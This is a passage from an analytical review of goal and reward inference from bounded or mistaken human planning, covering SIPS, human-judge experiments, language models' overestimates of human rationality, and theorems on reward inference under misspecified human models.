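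The extra-cost method is also slow. On imperfect paths it took about 39 seconds per move in Block Words, where SIPS took 4.4, and about 330 seconds in the intrusion task, where SIPS took 27. The gap was smaller in the mazes, where it took 3.1 seconds and SIPS took 0.9. Someone who wants to help a player during the game may reasonably accept SIPS's lower accuracy for its speed. The scores also don't fully reflect the extra-cost method's trouble with unreachable goals, because most of these tasks didn't allow irreversible failure.

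If the human players made few mistakes and never got stuck, their sequences would suit the extra-cost method very well. Running that method on the same 150 sequences would take little effort. If it scored higher than the bounded planner, that would mean the bounded planner had saved computation without helping to identify the goals, at least in puzzles like these.

### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

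In the mismatch tests, the researchers generated moves with one version of the bounded planner and inferred goals with another, so they knew exactly how far the assumed planner was from the real one. They couldn't know this for people.

In the mazes, accuracy depended on the search budget that SIPS assumed. When SIPS assumed an average of 38 states but the simulated player examined only 8, accuracy was 0.53. When it assumed the correct 8, accuracy on these hasty players was 0.73, the same as for patient players under matched settings. Average budgets of 19 and 38 gave a similar drop, from 0.80 to 0.60. The wrong assumption seems to account for nearly all of the poor performance on hasty players in the mazes, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of it to the randomness of those players' behaviour. SIPS still scored 0.77 when it assumed a hasty player and the real one was patient,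 so the opposite mistake did no harm. Perhaps a model that assumes short searches gives some probability to almost any mistake, while one that assumes long searches gives early blunders too little.

Each of those drops is about six sequences out of thirty, so the exact sizes aren't reliable. Some wrong assumptions also gave higher accuracy than the correct ones. In Block Words, assuming a budget of 38 gave an accuracy of 0.90, while assuming the true average of 19 gave 0.80. Exact inference wouldn't be more accurate under a wrong assumption on average, so small differences in these tables are likely to be sampling noise. Changing the amount of search noise had little effect in either game.

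The heuristic had the biggest effect. In Block Words, the researchers compared their usual heuristic with a much cruder one that only counts unmet goal conditions. Suppose a player needs *n* on top of *k*, and another block is on *n*. The player has to move that block before putting *n* on *k*. The crude count stays the same until *n* is in place, so a planner using it doesn't treat clearing the way as progress.

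| Heuristic the player used | Observer assumes the usual estimate | Observer assumes the crude count |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Crude count | 0.43 | 0.37 |

For players with the usual estimate, the wrong assumption cut accuracy from 0.77 to 0.33, or from about 23 correct answers in thirty to 10. This gap is too large to be due to chance. These players' moves were informative, but the observer assumed a player who hardly knew which way to go and who might therefore make almost any move, whatever word they wanted. The goals of players who did use the crude count were hard to infer under either assumption, because their moves were close to random.

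In the mazes, Manhattan distance and a maze distance that ignores only the doors were both sensible heuristics. According to the appendix, SIPS scored 0.83 on Manhattan players when it assumed Manhattan distance and 0.77 when it assumed maze distance. On maze-distance players, it scored 0.80 when it assumed Manhattan distance and 0.90 when it assumed maze distance. The main table instead lists 0.90 as the score on maze-distance players when SIPS assumed Manhattan distance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use that 0.90 as their example of accuracy improving when the real player is better than the assumed one. If the appendix is right, accuracy did not improve in that example, since 0.80 is slightly lower than the 0.83 SIPS scored when it correctly assumed Manhattan distance.

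The main text describes SIPS as relatively robust to these mismatches, but the appendix leaves open whether an observer needs a good model of someone's heuristic to infer their goal accurately. The Block Words result suggests that the observer at least needs to avoid a very bad model. The score of 0.73 on human players, with the usual estimate assumed, is evidence that this heuristic was not a disastrous choice for them. The researchers didn't also run the human sequences with the crude count, so we don't know whether the choice of heuristic matters as much for people as for simulated players.

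Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that their model can't capture all of human planning but is a "reasonable approximation". So they take the human scores as evidence about how people plan as well as about how well SIPS infers goals. The scores are better evidence about goal inference. This planner was good enough for SIPS to identify about three quarters of the goals late in the game, in two small puzzles where the rules were known and the right goal was on a short list. The scores are weak evidence about planning because optimal agents produced nearly the same ones and the researchers didn't report what mistakes people made.

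The area chair who oversaw the review of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper found the new results somewhat hard to evaluate in a short response, and recommended acceptance provided that the researchers acknowledged planner misspecification and the difficulty of estimating the model as limitations. The published limitations section discusses the finite list of goals and the simple environments but doesn't mention misspecification. The warnings about it are next to the results and in the appendix.

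### Later tests with players

To settle the matter, a study would need to assign goals to many players, include players who fail, and run several methods on the same moves. Some later work with related models instead collected data from people judging goals. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) showed people 16 paths that the researchers had designed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their 2024 model against people guessing words in Block Words.

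For *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) recruited 100 people online and asked each to solve 23 problems in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a marked square. Nine of the problems had no solution, and players could press a button to say so. The researchers excluded five people for abnormal responses and compared the rest with a planner that, like the SIPS planner, searches a limited distance ahead, acts and then searches again. Unlike SIPS, it can also report that a goal is unreachable, which it does if its search goes long enough without finding new positions.

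On maps where two possible goals called for different moves at a key step, 88% of the players made the move the researchers expected, while the planner made it 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't infer goals from the players' moves, but the figures can be used for a rough estimate. If both goals are equally likely and the rates are the same for each, an observer who assumes the players act like the planner would be 82% sure of the goal after seeing the key step but right 88% of the time, and so slightly too cautious. However, the researchers designed these maps so that one step would separate the goals, and ordinary behaviour seldom separates them so clearly.

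The planner matched people less well when the goal was impossible. Players took about 15 steps on average before they declared a problem unsolvable, while the planner took about 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in online experiments are impatient, and note that a few players saw that the goal was impossible before they moved. An observer who assumed this planner would expect people to keep trying for more than twice as many steps as they did. This error could not have shown up in the successful sequences from the 2020 data.

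The study also recorded how long people thought, which SIPS ignores. On maps with an easy goal and a hard one, players thought for an average of 2.84 seconds about the easy goal and 7.75 about the hard one. The planner's search effort, rescaled so that its total matched the players' total thinking time, was 1.41 and 8.24 seconds. When the goal had two good routes, players took 6.83 seconds instead of 5.94, and the planner's figure rose from 5.68 to 7.04. A pause is therefore weak evidence about what someone wants, and it could help most when their moves fit several goals equally well.

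*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposed a test that would address more of the gaps. The researchers planned to learn from each person's play how reliably they choose good moves, using a version of the model in which that reliability can change from one state to another. They would then give this model and an ordinary Boltzmann-rational one the opening part of new paths by the same people, eight paths from each of 20 players, and compare how much probability each model assigned to the true goal. Because the models would receive only the opening moves, they would have to infer the goal early enough for the answer to be useful. The preprint reports no result for this test because the researchers had not yet collected the human data.

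## Whether human judges assume the same kind of planner

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called their planner a reasonable approximation of human planning and said that it also resembles "our intuitive theories of other people's minds". The second claim is about onlookers, so it could be true even if the planner were a poor model of the players. The evidence for it comes from data from human judges.

### Do judges expect short-sighted plans?

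In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through Doors, Keys & Gems and judged the player's goal every six time steps. The researchers had designed the paths, six of which contained a detour or ended in failure. Over all the paths, the probabilities from SIPS correlated with the judges' average at 0.89, and those from the Boltzmann-rational observer at 0.51. For the player who turns back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The Boltzmann observer had two advantages, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the paths in advance and picked a noise setting that brought its probabilities closer to the human range.

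A model's probabilities can correlate highly with the judges' and still differ from them. If judges gave three gems probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a model gave them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the judges would be confident and the model's probabilities would be nearly equal. Averaging can also hide disagreement among the judges. If half are sure of blue and half are sure of yellow, their average is the same as if every judge were undecided between the two. The pilot had few judges and used paths chosen to show planning mistakes, so it was mostly a reason to run a larger study.

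Arwa Alanqary, Zhi-Xuan and four other researchers ran one the next year, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. Their simulated person could make three kinds of mistake. It could plan too briefly, as in the 2020 model, slip and take a random action instead of the planned one, or confuse its goal for a while, so that someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer". The researchers then removed each kind of mistake in turn to see whether the match with human judges got worse. For comparison, they also included a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed penalty per step instead of the discounting that had distorted its answers in 2020.

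Eighteen judges rated 16 maze paths, and 27 judges each rated 10 of 16 block-stacking sequences. The researchers had designed all of these to contain a particular kind of mistake or none. The full model's correlation with the average judgement was 0.87 in the mazes (without goal confusion, since a gem is hard to confuse with another) and 0.86 in Block Words. This is how it compared with the reduced versions and the Boltzmann agent:

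| Paths shown to the judges | Mazes | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full model best | Full model best |
| Misspelled words | Not tested | Full model best |
| Short-sighted plans | Full model best | Some other models slightly better |
| Slips | Models with slips alone slightly better | Some other models slightly better |

The mazes provide the clearest support for limited planning. In one, the player uses up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and can't open the second. Judges inferred that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though the gem was now out of reach. The Boltzmann agent's probability for red fell at that moment, and its probability for yellow rose because yellow was the only gem still reachable without a key.

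In Block Words, short-sighted plans take only one or two extra actions to undo, and the Boltzmann model matched the judges well on them. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that noise in the actions can account for such brief mistakes. The model without slips did worst on every type of sequence in that game. Judges therefore seem to need to allow for slips in Block Words, but the evidence that they assume a limited search is much weaker there.

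An average search budget of 18 states fitted the judges best in both games. This was the smallest of the four averages the researchers tried and less than half the 38 that SIPS assumed for the human players. If judges do expect such short searches, they err on the safer side, because assuming a hasty player when the real one was patient did no harm in the simulated mazes. But the researchers tried only two values for each budget parameter, so this is weak evidence of how much search judges expect. In the mazes, the Boltzmann agent fitted the judges best at the noisiest of its six settings, where a correct move is about 1.3 times as likely as one that wastes two steps. An even noisier agent might have fitted better.

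One feature of the scoring slightly favours the full model. Judges earned money for naming the goal the designers had in mind, and the researchers excluded people who scored too low or failed comprehension checks (two in the mazes and five in Block Words). Some of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have had a different idea of what a mistake looks like.

A study by Zhang and colleagues using the box-pushing game Sokoban provides independent support. The 95 participants first solved the puzzles themselves, then judged which of two positions someone else was pushing a box towards. The experimenters had chosen the moves and pauses, so no real player was pursuing either goal. Each example showed two forced moves and then one revealing step. Of the models compared, the one that assumed the researchers' limited-search planner matched the participants' judgements best. A model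 based on how far the moves fell short of an optimal plan matched them much less well.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of maps. Zhang and colleagues designed two of their three map types so that the observed actions would fit both goals equally well at no extra cost. An extra-cost observer cannot tell the goals apart on those maps. The simulated planner sometimes preferred one of the equally good moves, so its moves still carried some information about the goal.

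### What else judges allow for

People expect slips, mistakes that no search limit can explain, and apparently allow for them even when they can't identify them. After each judge's last two examples, Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the person in the example had made a mistake. When there was one, 81% of judges in the mazes and 70% in Block Words said yes, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Even so, a model with slips fitted their goal inferences better than one without.

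Temptation is a different kind of failing. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it:

$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + k \times \text{delay}}$$

With *k* = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If the same choice is 30 days away, $100 is worth $3.23 and $110 a day later is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100.

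In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and ends up eating there. An optimal planner who preferred the café would have eaten at the café, and if she preferred donuts she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. Alice prefers the café from a distance but doesn't foresee that the smell of donuts will tempt her. Beth has the same weakness, knows it, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A short planning search is a poor explanation for what either woman does, because the map is small and they know where everything is.

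Evans and colleagues showed the two routes to 120 judges, split into two groups, who had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. For each route, the judges rated four explanations, the ones that people in an earlier pilot had most often written in their own words. They rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other options included a wish for variety and, for Beth, a liking for long walks.

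Such assumptions can reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues describe a person who eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once. An observer who allows only for random noise infers a preference for donuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the route to one of the donut meals suggests that the person abandoned a plan and gave in to temptation. The model also allows for false beliefs. Beth's long route would make sense if she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop was closed, and the model then has to weigh how much she likes noodles against how sure she was that the shop was open.

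Judges also have expectations before anybody moves. In Sokoban, when only one of the two goals was achievable, Zhang and colleagues found that judges gave it an average probability of 0.59. Difficulty explained this better than possibility did. A simple formula adds 5 to the length of the shortest solution to get a difficulty score, and treats an impossible goal as if its solution took 26 steps:

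$$P(A) = \frac{\text{difficulty of } B}{\text{difficulty of } A + \text{difficulty of } B}$$

An achievable goal five steps away has a score of 10 and an impossible one has a score of 31, so the formula gives the achievable goal a probability of 31/41, or about 76%. Across 20 maps, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' starting beliefs. Once the judges saw an informative move, whether a goal was achievable hardly mattered.

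Pauses had a smaller effect than moves. On maps with an easy goal and a hard one, judges started at 0.69 for the easy goal and rose to 0.86 if the player made the key move quickly, but only to 0.75 if the player paused for longer. On maps where one goal had a single good route and the other had two, judges were at 0.58 for the single-route goal after a quick move and 0.56 after a slow one. The players' thinking times in the earlier phase also differed far more on the easy-and-hard maps. Adding pauses to the best model improved its fit only on the maps with an easy goal, and not over the whole data set.

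Physical effort matters too. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, showed 60 people pictures of one or two human hands gripping some of five stacked blocks. In half the trials, the judges rated which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In the rest, they knew the final arrangement and rated which of two first actions had led to it. Their model, GenEA, correlated at 0.88 with the judges' ratings.

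GenEA works through the possible sequences of picking up a block, setting it aside and placing it. For each action it calculates a path for the hand, adds a small error in where a block ends up, and runs a physics simulation to see what falls. Then it adds up the kinetic energy of the movements and makes low-energy plans exponentially more likely:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{goal}) \propto \exp(-\kappa \times \text{kinetic energy})$$

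Simulating gravity matters because a person can sometimes pull out one block and let the ones above it drop into place, which saves several movements. A version of the model without gravity fitted the judges' responses significantly worse.

GenEA penalizes movement but not the effort of searching for a plan. For the penalty, Shah and colleagues tried kinetic energy, plan length and a measure of how sharply the movements accelerate, and kinetic energy gave the most consistent match. The simulated person never stops searching too early, so in this respect GenEA is closer to the Boltzmann-rational model than to SIPS, although it applies noise to whole plans instead of single actions.

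The correlation of 0.88 without any limit on search doesn't make the bounded planner unnecessary, because the trials were short problems with two options each and weren't designed around people who plan badly. A model built on the assumption that people move sensibly and with little effort can do well on such trials. The mazes with wasted keys are a harder test of that assumption, and nobody has run GenEA on them. The similar correlation of 0.87 for the mazes doesn't mean that the two models are equally good, since a correlation depends on which examples the researchers chose.

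### What language models assume about people

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so one might expect them to have a fair idea of how people go wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. The researchers asked each language model to predict what a person would choose, and compared its predictions with people's real choices and with the option that has the highest expected value (each payoff times its probability, added up). These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

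| | With the highest expected value | With people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

The stronger models generally predicted that people would be more rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

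They also tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices, on 47 examples from an earlier psychology experiment. In each example, a person picks one of several sets of objects, and the observer infers which objects that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges, though the model had done much worse at predicting people's choices between gambles. Liu and colleagues explain the high correlation by noting that human judges also treat other people as more rational than they are. The comparison between the two results is imperfect because the tasks differ, and both tasks involve single choices instead of plans.

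These models date from 2024, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced language models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, whereas in tasks about beliefs the advanced large models often gave rational ones. But they studied biases in the models' own answers, and a system can make human-like choices without predicting other people's well. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, a short news item by Priyadarshini, reports a study that found the same overestimate in strategic situations, but it is weak evidence because it is only a brief secondhand account. Shah and colleagues gave their block problems to ChatGPT v5, which matched the human judges less well than GenEA did, so its agreement with judges on simple choices may not extend to physical plans.

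This matters for goal inference because some systems now use a language model in place of an explicit planner. The dialogue method GOOD asks a language model to play the user under each candidate goal, so it depends on the model playing a believable user. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o make the gambling choices as if it were a participant, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with those that maximise expected value. Such a simulated user would rarely make the mistakes that a helper most needs to recognise.

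### When judges are wrong about players

A model's agreement with human judges shows what people assume about planners, but those assumptions can be wrong. Suppose judges see someone walk past the turning to treasure B and then come back, and they conclude that the person was heading for treasure A and had forgotten a key. If people who want B overshoot the turning just as often as people who want A go back for a key, the judges and any model that agrees with them will be right only half the time.

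Evans and colleagues use human judges as a standard, on the stated assumption that people are good at inferring the preferences of others when the situation is simple and familiar from daily life. That seems plausible for keys, cafés and donuts, because most people have forgotten a key or given in to a snack, and have watched friends do the same and heard the explanation afterwards. It is much less plausible for gambles, because people rarely find out why somebody chose as they did. Puzzles are in between. The Sokoban judges had just struggled with the same maps, which probably taught them what was hard. A judge who had only watched might expect too much of the player.

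Zhang and colleagues had both player and judge data for the same Sokoban maps, which also allows a rough check. On the maps where the key step was meant to reveal the goal, 88% of players made the expected move. Before that step, judges gave the achievable goal an average probability of 0.56. If the 88% applies equally to both goals, then by Bayes' rule this probability should have risen to 0.90 after a move towards the achievable goal and fallen to 0.15 after a move towards the impossible one. The judges' averages were 0.81 and 0.24, so on these maps they drew the right conclusion but were a little too cautious. This is weak evidence, though, because the judges' probabilities were converted from a six-point confidence scale.

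In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also built a model of the judges directly from the players' actual move frequencies and thinking times. The model that used the simulated planner matched the judges about as well as this one, or better. The researchers take this to mean that their planner describes human behaviour well. It could equally mean that judges have a simplified picture of other people, and that the planner resembles this picture more than it resembles the people themselves. Noise in the players' frequencies would also make the model built from them match the judges less well.

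To settle the matter, researchers could show judges recordings of real players with assigned goals, then count how often the judges and each model named the right goal. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 75 recorded maze sequences from players with known goals, but the judges in their pilot saw the ten designed paths instead. We therefore don't know whether ordinary onlookers would do better or worse than the 79% that SIPS scored on those recordings. If onlookers scored 95%, the planner would be missing something that people know about each other, but if they scored 70%, matching judges more closely would make the model worse at inferring goals.

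People's impressions can't replace that test. Liu and colleagues warn that a system that behaves rationally can look human to a casual observer even when it doesn't behave as people do. Someone who reviews a machine's guesses about a stranger's goals will tend to approve the guesses they would have made themselves, and will miss any error they share with the machine.

Modeling the planner that human judges assume is still useful, even if that planner doesn't describe other humans accurately, because a machine that works near people has to predict how they will interpret its movements. Suppose a robot can reach either of two doors by going straight ahead and turning at the end. If it takes a slightly less efficient route and drifts towards the left door early, people can tell where it is going and step aside. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of use for their model, in planning actions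 that convey a machine's intentions.

The same theory can help a machine understand people, provided they know it is watching. A person who wants a robot to fetch the blue cup may reach for it slowly and look back, because that would make the goal obvious to another human. The person's behaviour then depends on what they expect an observer to infer, so a machine that reasons like a human observer has an advantage.

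That advantage disappears when the person isn't trying to communicate, as when they are absorbed in a puzzle. A helper then needs the most accurate model of the player it can get, but its conclusion may look strange to other people watching. In that case, the helper could also use the judges' theory to work out that it needs to explain its offer of help.

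## A landing game and simulated biases: how an error in the planner changes the inferred reward

No helper will ever have a perfect model of the person it is watching, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward it infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a mathematical relation between the two errors, then tested it on simulated people and on a landing game played by ten real people.

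Here the observer infers a reward function instead of picking from a list of goals. It knows the function's form but not one or more of the numbers in it, written *θ*, such as how many points a destination is worth. It chooses the *θ* that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed planner. If every value of *θ* was equally likely beforehand, this choice is the peak of the posterior.

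### The distance between two planners

Hong and colleagues measured the error in a planner model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *p(a)* is the actual probability that the person takes action *a*, and *q(a)* is the probability under the model. The ratio measures how much the model underestimates the action's probability, and the sum averages the ratio's logarithm over the person's actual behavior. Suppose a model gives a customer an even chance of buying chocolate or vanilla ice cream. If the customer actually buys chocolate 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01, and if they buy it 90% of the time, it is about 0.37. The divergence is infinite if people sometimes do things that are impossible under the model, as when an observer assumes perfect planning and the woman in the corridor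 walks to the locked storeroom.

### A tiny difference with a large effect

The first theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there could be a person who stays within that limit in every state but still causes the observer's squared error in *θ* to be more than half the largest possible.

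In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers have higher rewards when *θ* is near 0, and high numbers do when it is near 1. The person's *θ* is near 0, but a bias makes them overweight a tiny range of numbers next to 1 by a factor of a billion. The observer sees one choice, which falls in that range, and infers that *θ* is near 1.

The exact numbers in the sliver are the person's most likely choices, but the sliver is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks one of them. To keep the divergence down to 0.01, it must be narrow enough that only about one choice in 2,000 falls in it. If the observer had seen ten choices, all ten would have to fall in such slivers, and the odds against that are about 10<sup>33</sup> to one. Hong and colleagues accept that their construction is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

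### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem requires the person's behaviour and the assumed model both to be *strongly log-concave* in *θ*. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against *θ*, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant *c*. Such a curve has at most one peak. The expected squared error in the reward is then limited by the average divergence over the states the person visits:

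$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The true parameter is *θ\** and the inferred one is *θ̃*. The person's real policy, *π\**, and assumed policy, *π̃*, each give the probability of every action in each state.

With plenty of data, the observer infers the *θ* whose simulated behaviour has the smallest divergence from the person's. If the divergence at the true value is *D*, the divergence at the inferred value is between zero and *D*, so the two differ by at most *D*. Log-concavity means that moving a distance *d* from the inferred value raises the divergence by at least *cd*²/2. When *d* is the distance to the true value, *cd*²/2 ≤ *D*, so *d*² ≤ 2*D*/*c*. This version of the argument only needs the assumed model to be log-concave, which the observer can check.

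In the ice cream example, let *θ* be how much more the customer likes chocolate, and suppose the model is Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 1. A customer who likes both flavours equally buys chocolate 57% of the time because it is at the front of the counter. The observer doesn't know about the counter and infers *θ* = 0.28. If *θ* can only lie between −3 and 3, then *c* is about 0.045 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.66. If *θ* can lie between −6 and 6, *c* falls to about 0.0025 and the same divergence allows an error of up to 2.8. The bound is weaker over the wider range because someone with a very strong preference nearly always buys the same flavour, so their purchases reveal little about how strong the preference is.

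Hong and colleagues also use ice cream to explain the condition. If someone already prefers chocolate, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. The condition fails when an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows and then becomes attractive again. In their example of a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move if *θ* is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The probability of going up is the same at *θ* = 1 as at *θ* = 9, so a small error in the model can move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

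It also fails for a planner that stops searching before it reaches the reward in question. That planner behaves the same whatever the reward is worth, so *c* is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Bounded planners are bounded because they stop searching early, so this is a serious gap in applying the theorem to them.

Hong and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But their theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, and reducing that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. A mistake in the planner matters when it looks like a difference in what the person wants. Suppose a third of customers leave the shop without buying anything, and a model puts that at 1%. The divergence is about 0.9, but the observer still gets *θ* right because the mistake has nothing to do with flavours. A second model is correct about people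 leaving but wrongly assumes that the counter favours chocolate. Its divergence is below 0.01, yet an observer using it gets *θ* wrong by 0.28.

The same holds for a short list of goals. With enough evidence, the observer settles on the goal whose simulated behaviour is closest to the person's, so even with a wrong planner it infers the true goal as long as that goal is still the closest match. This may be why misjudging the search noise had little effect on SIPS's inferences, while a very poor heuristic ruined them.

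### Misjudging how patient someone is

Hong and colleagues also worked out how far the divergence can grow if the observer misjudges how much a person discounts the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If the observer assumes a factor of *γ̃* and the person's is *γ\**, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

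where |*A*| is the number of available actions and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to

$$\frac{2 \times 4 \times 1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.2} = 40$$

That bound is too large to be informative. With rewards between −1 and 1, the assumed model never gives an action a probability below about one in 1.5 billion, so the divergence can't exceed about 21 however wrong the model is. To bring the bound below 1, the observer would have to know the discount factor to within about 0.001, and would still have to multiply the bound by 2/*c* to limit the error in the reward. The formula does show that the divergence goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other.

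Even that depends on how many reward functions the observer considers. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if every reward function is possible, the standard models can't guarantee a good inference when the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong. Suppose someone gets 900 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel out, so the person doesn't care whether they pass through. An observer who assumes 0.91 calculates a net loss of 10 points and expects a person with this reward function to avoid the room. When the person walks through it, the observer rules out the true reward function. If both amounts were 1,000 times larger, the calculated loss would be too, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large effect.

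The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single *θ* fits the data best, and their experiments had only one unknown number, which excludes rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true one is still among them. Limiting the possible goals to three gems is a very tight restriction of this kind.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by squared distance. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but counts as a large error, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as nearly identical. Their own measure compares how two reward functions rank policies. They found that small differences in behaviour can correspond to large errors by this measure, even when there are only a few actions. For example, someone who faintly prefers tea behaves almost exactly like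 someone who faintly prefers coffee, so a slightly wrong model can reverse the inferred preference. A machine that maximises the inferred reward would then always serve the wrong drink, though the person may not mind much.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the damage by how much reward is lost when someone acts on the inferred reward function in a new environment. If a reward function close to the person's true one would fully explain their behaviour, acting on the learned reward does about as well as the person did. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the loss from the person's own mistakes. Under the same assumption, misjudging how randomly the person acts only rescales the reward. But the assumption is hard to meet for mistakes like the one in the corridor, because the reward that would explain a trip to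 a locked door isn't close to what the woman wants.

### Simulated players and ten real ones

The proofs don't show which case is typical, so Hong and colleagues ran experiments. In the simplest, a simulated walker crosses a small grid towards a goal worth 3 points, avoiding lava worth nothing. It can also stop early at a waypoint worth 1 point. Three moves in ten go in an unintended direction. Some walkers underestimated this risk and took the dangerous route to the goal too readily, while others undervalued later rewards and settled for the waypoint. The observer had to infer what the goal was worth while assuming that the walker had neither bias.

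In all three grids, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally. In one grid, misjudging the risk led to larger reward errors than in the other two, but also to a larger divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position, so the unknown reward parameter is effectively a goal. The researchers simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters and pilots who were still learning to fly, and again small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), most models of demonstrators don't account for changes in a learner's behaviour during the recording. Hong and colleagues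 avoided that complication by stopping the training at various points and treating each partly trained pilot as fixed.

For the human test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. An observer who assumed near-optimal flying might well mistake the crash site for the target. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then built a series of observer models that mixed it with a near-optimal one. As the share of the imitated policy rose, the divergence and the error in the pad's inferred position both fell, with no sudden jumps. They also tried the reverse, keeping the observer's model near-optimal and making the simulated pilot gradually more human, and saw the same pattern.

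The smooth decline is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The imitated policy also served as the person whose goal the observer had to infer, so the observer's model was moving towards the policy that produced the behaviour. The divergence therefore had to fall, since a model that is half imitated policy can never have a divergence above 0.69, whatever the other half is. The real finding is that the reward error also fell smoothly, which wasn't guaranteed.

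Real improvements to a model seldom work like this. A researcher who replaces the near-optimal pilot with one that plans only a few seconds ahead doesn't know whether people plan that way. The new model may be closer to people in some respects and further away in others, as with the two ice cream models. The experiment didn't include a bounded planner or any other independent theory of how people fly. It also pooled the ten players into one policy instead of inferring each player's goals. Pooling hides the differences between a player who always crashes to the left and one who hovers until the fuel runs out, but a helper would have to deal with each of them separately. Because only the pad's position was unknown, there was also little chance of mistaking a flying error for some other preference, such as a liking for soft landings.

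### The short-sighted walker

The year before, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had reached a less reassuring result in *Human irrationality*, using larger errors in the planner. They started from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. They changed one part of the equation at a time to simulate eight kinds of people. Some chose partly at random, some overestimated their control over events or expected good luck, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

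The simulated people acted in 20 small random worlds, and an observer tried to infer which of 64 reward functions each one had. When the observer knew the person's bias, the bias often helped. At the right strength and with enough data, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make the reward easier to infer than it was from a perfectly rational person's behaviour. But when the observer wrongly assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

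The clearest example is a walker on an icy grid with two rewards, a close one at the bottom and a more distant one at the top, each worth between 0 and 4 points. The walker looks at most four steps ahead, so it sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A Boltzmann-rational walker would usually do that only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller.

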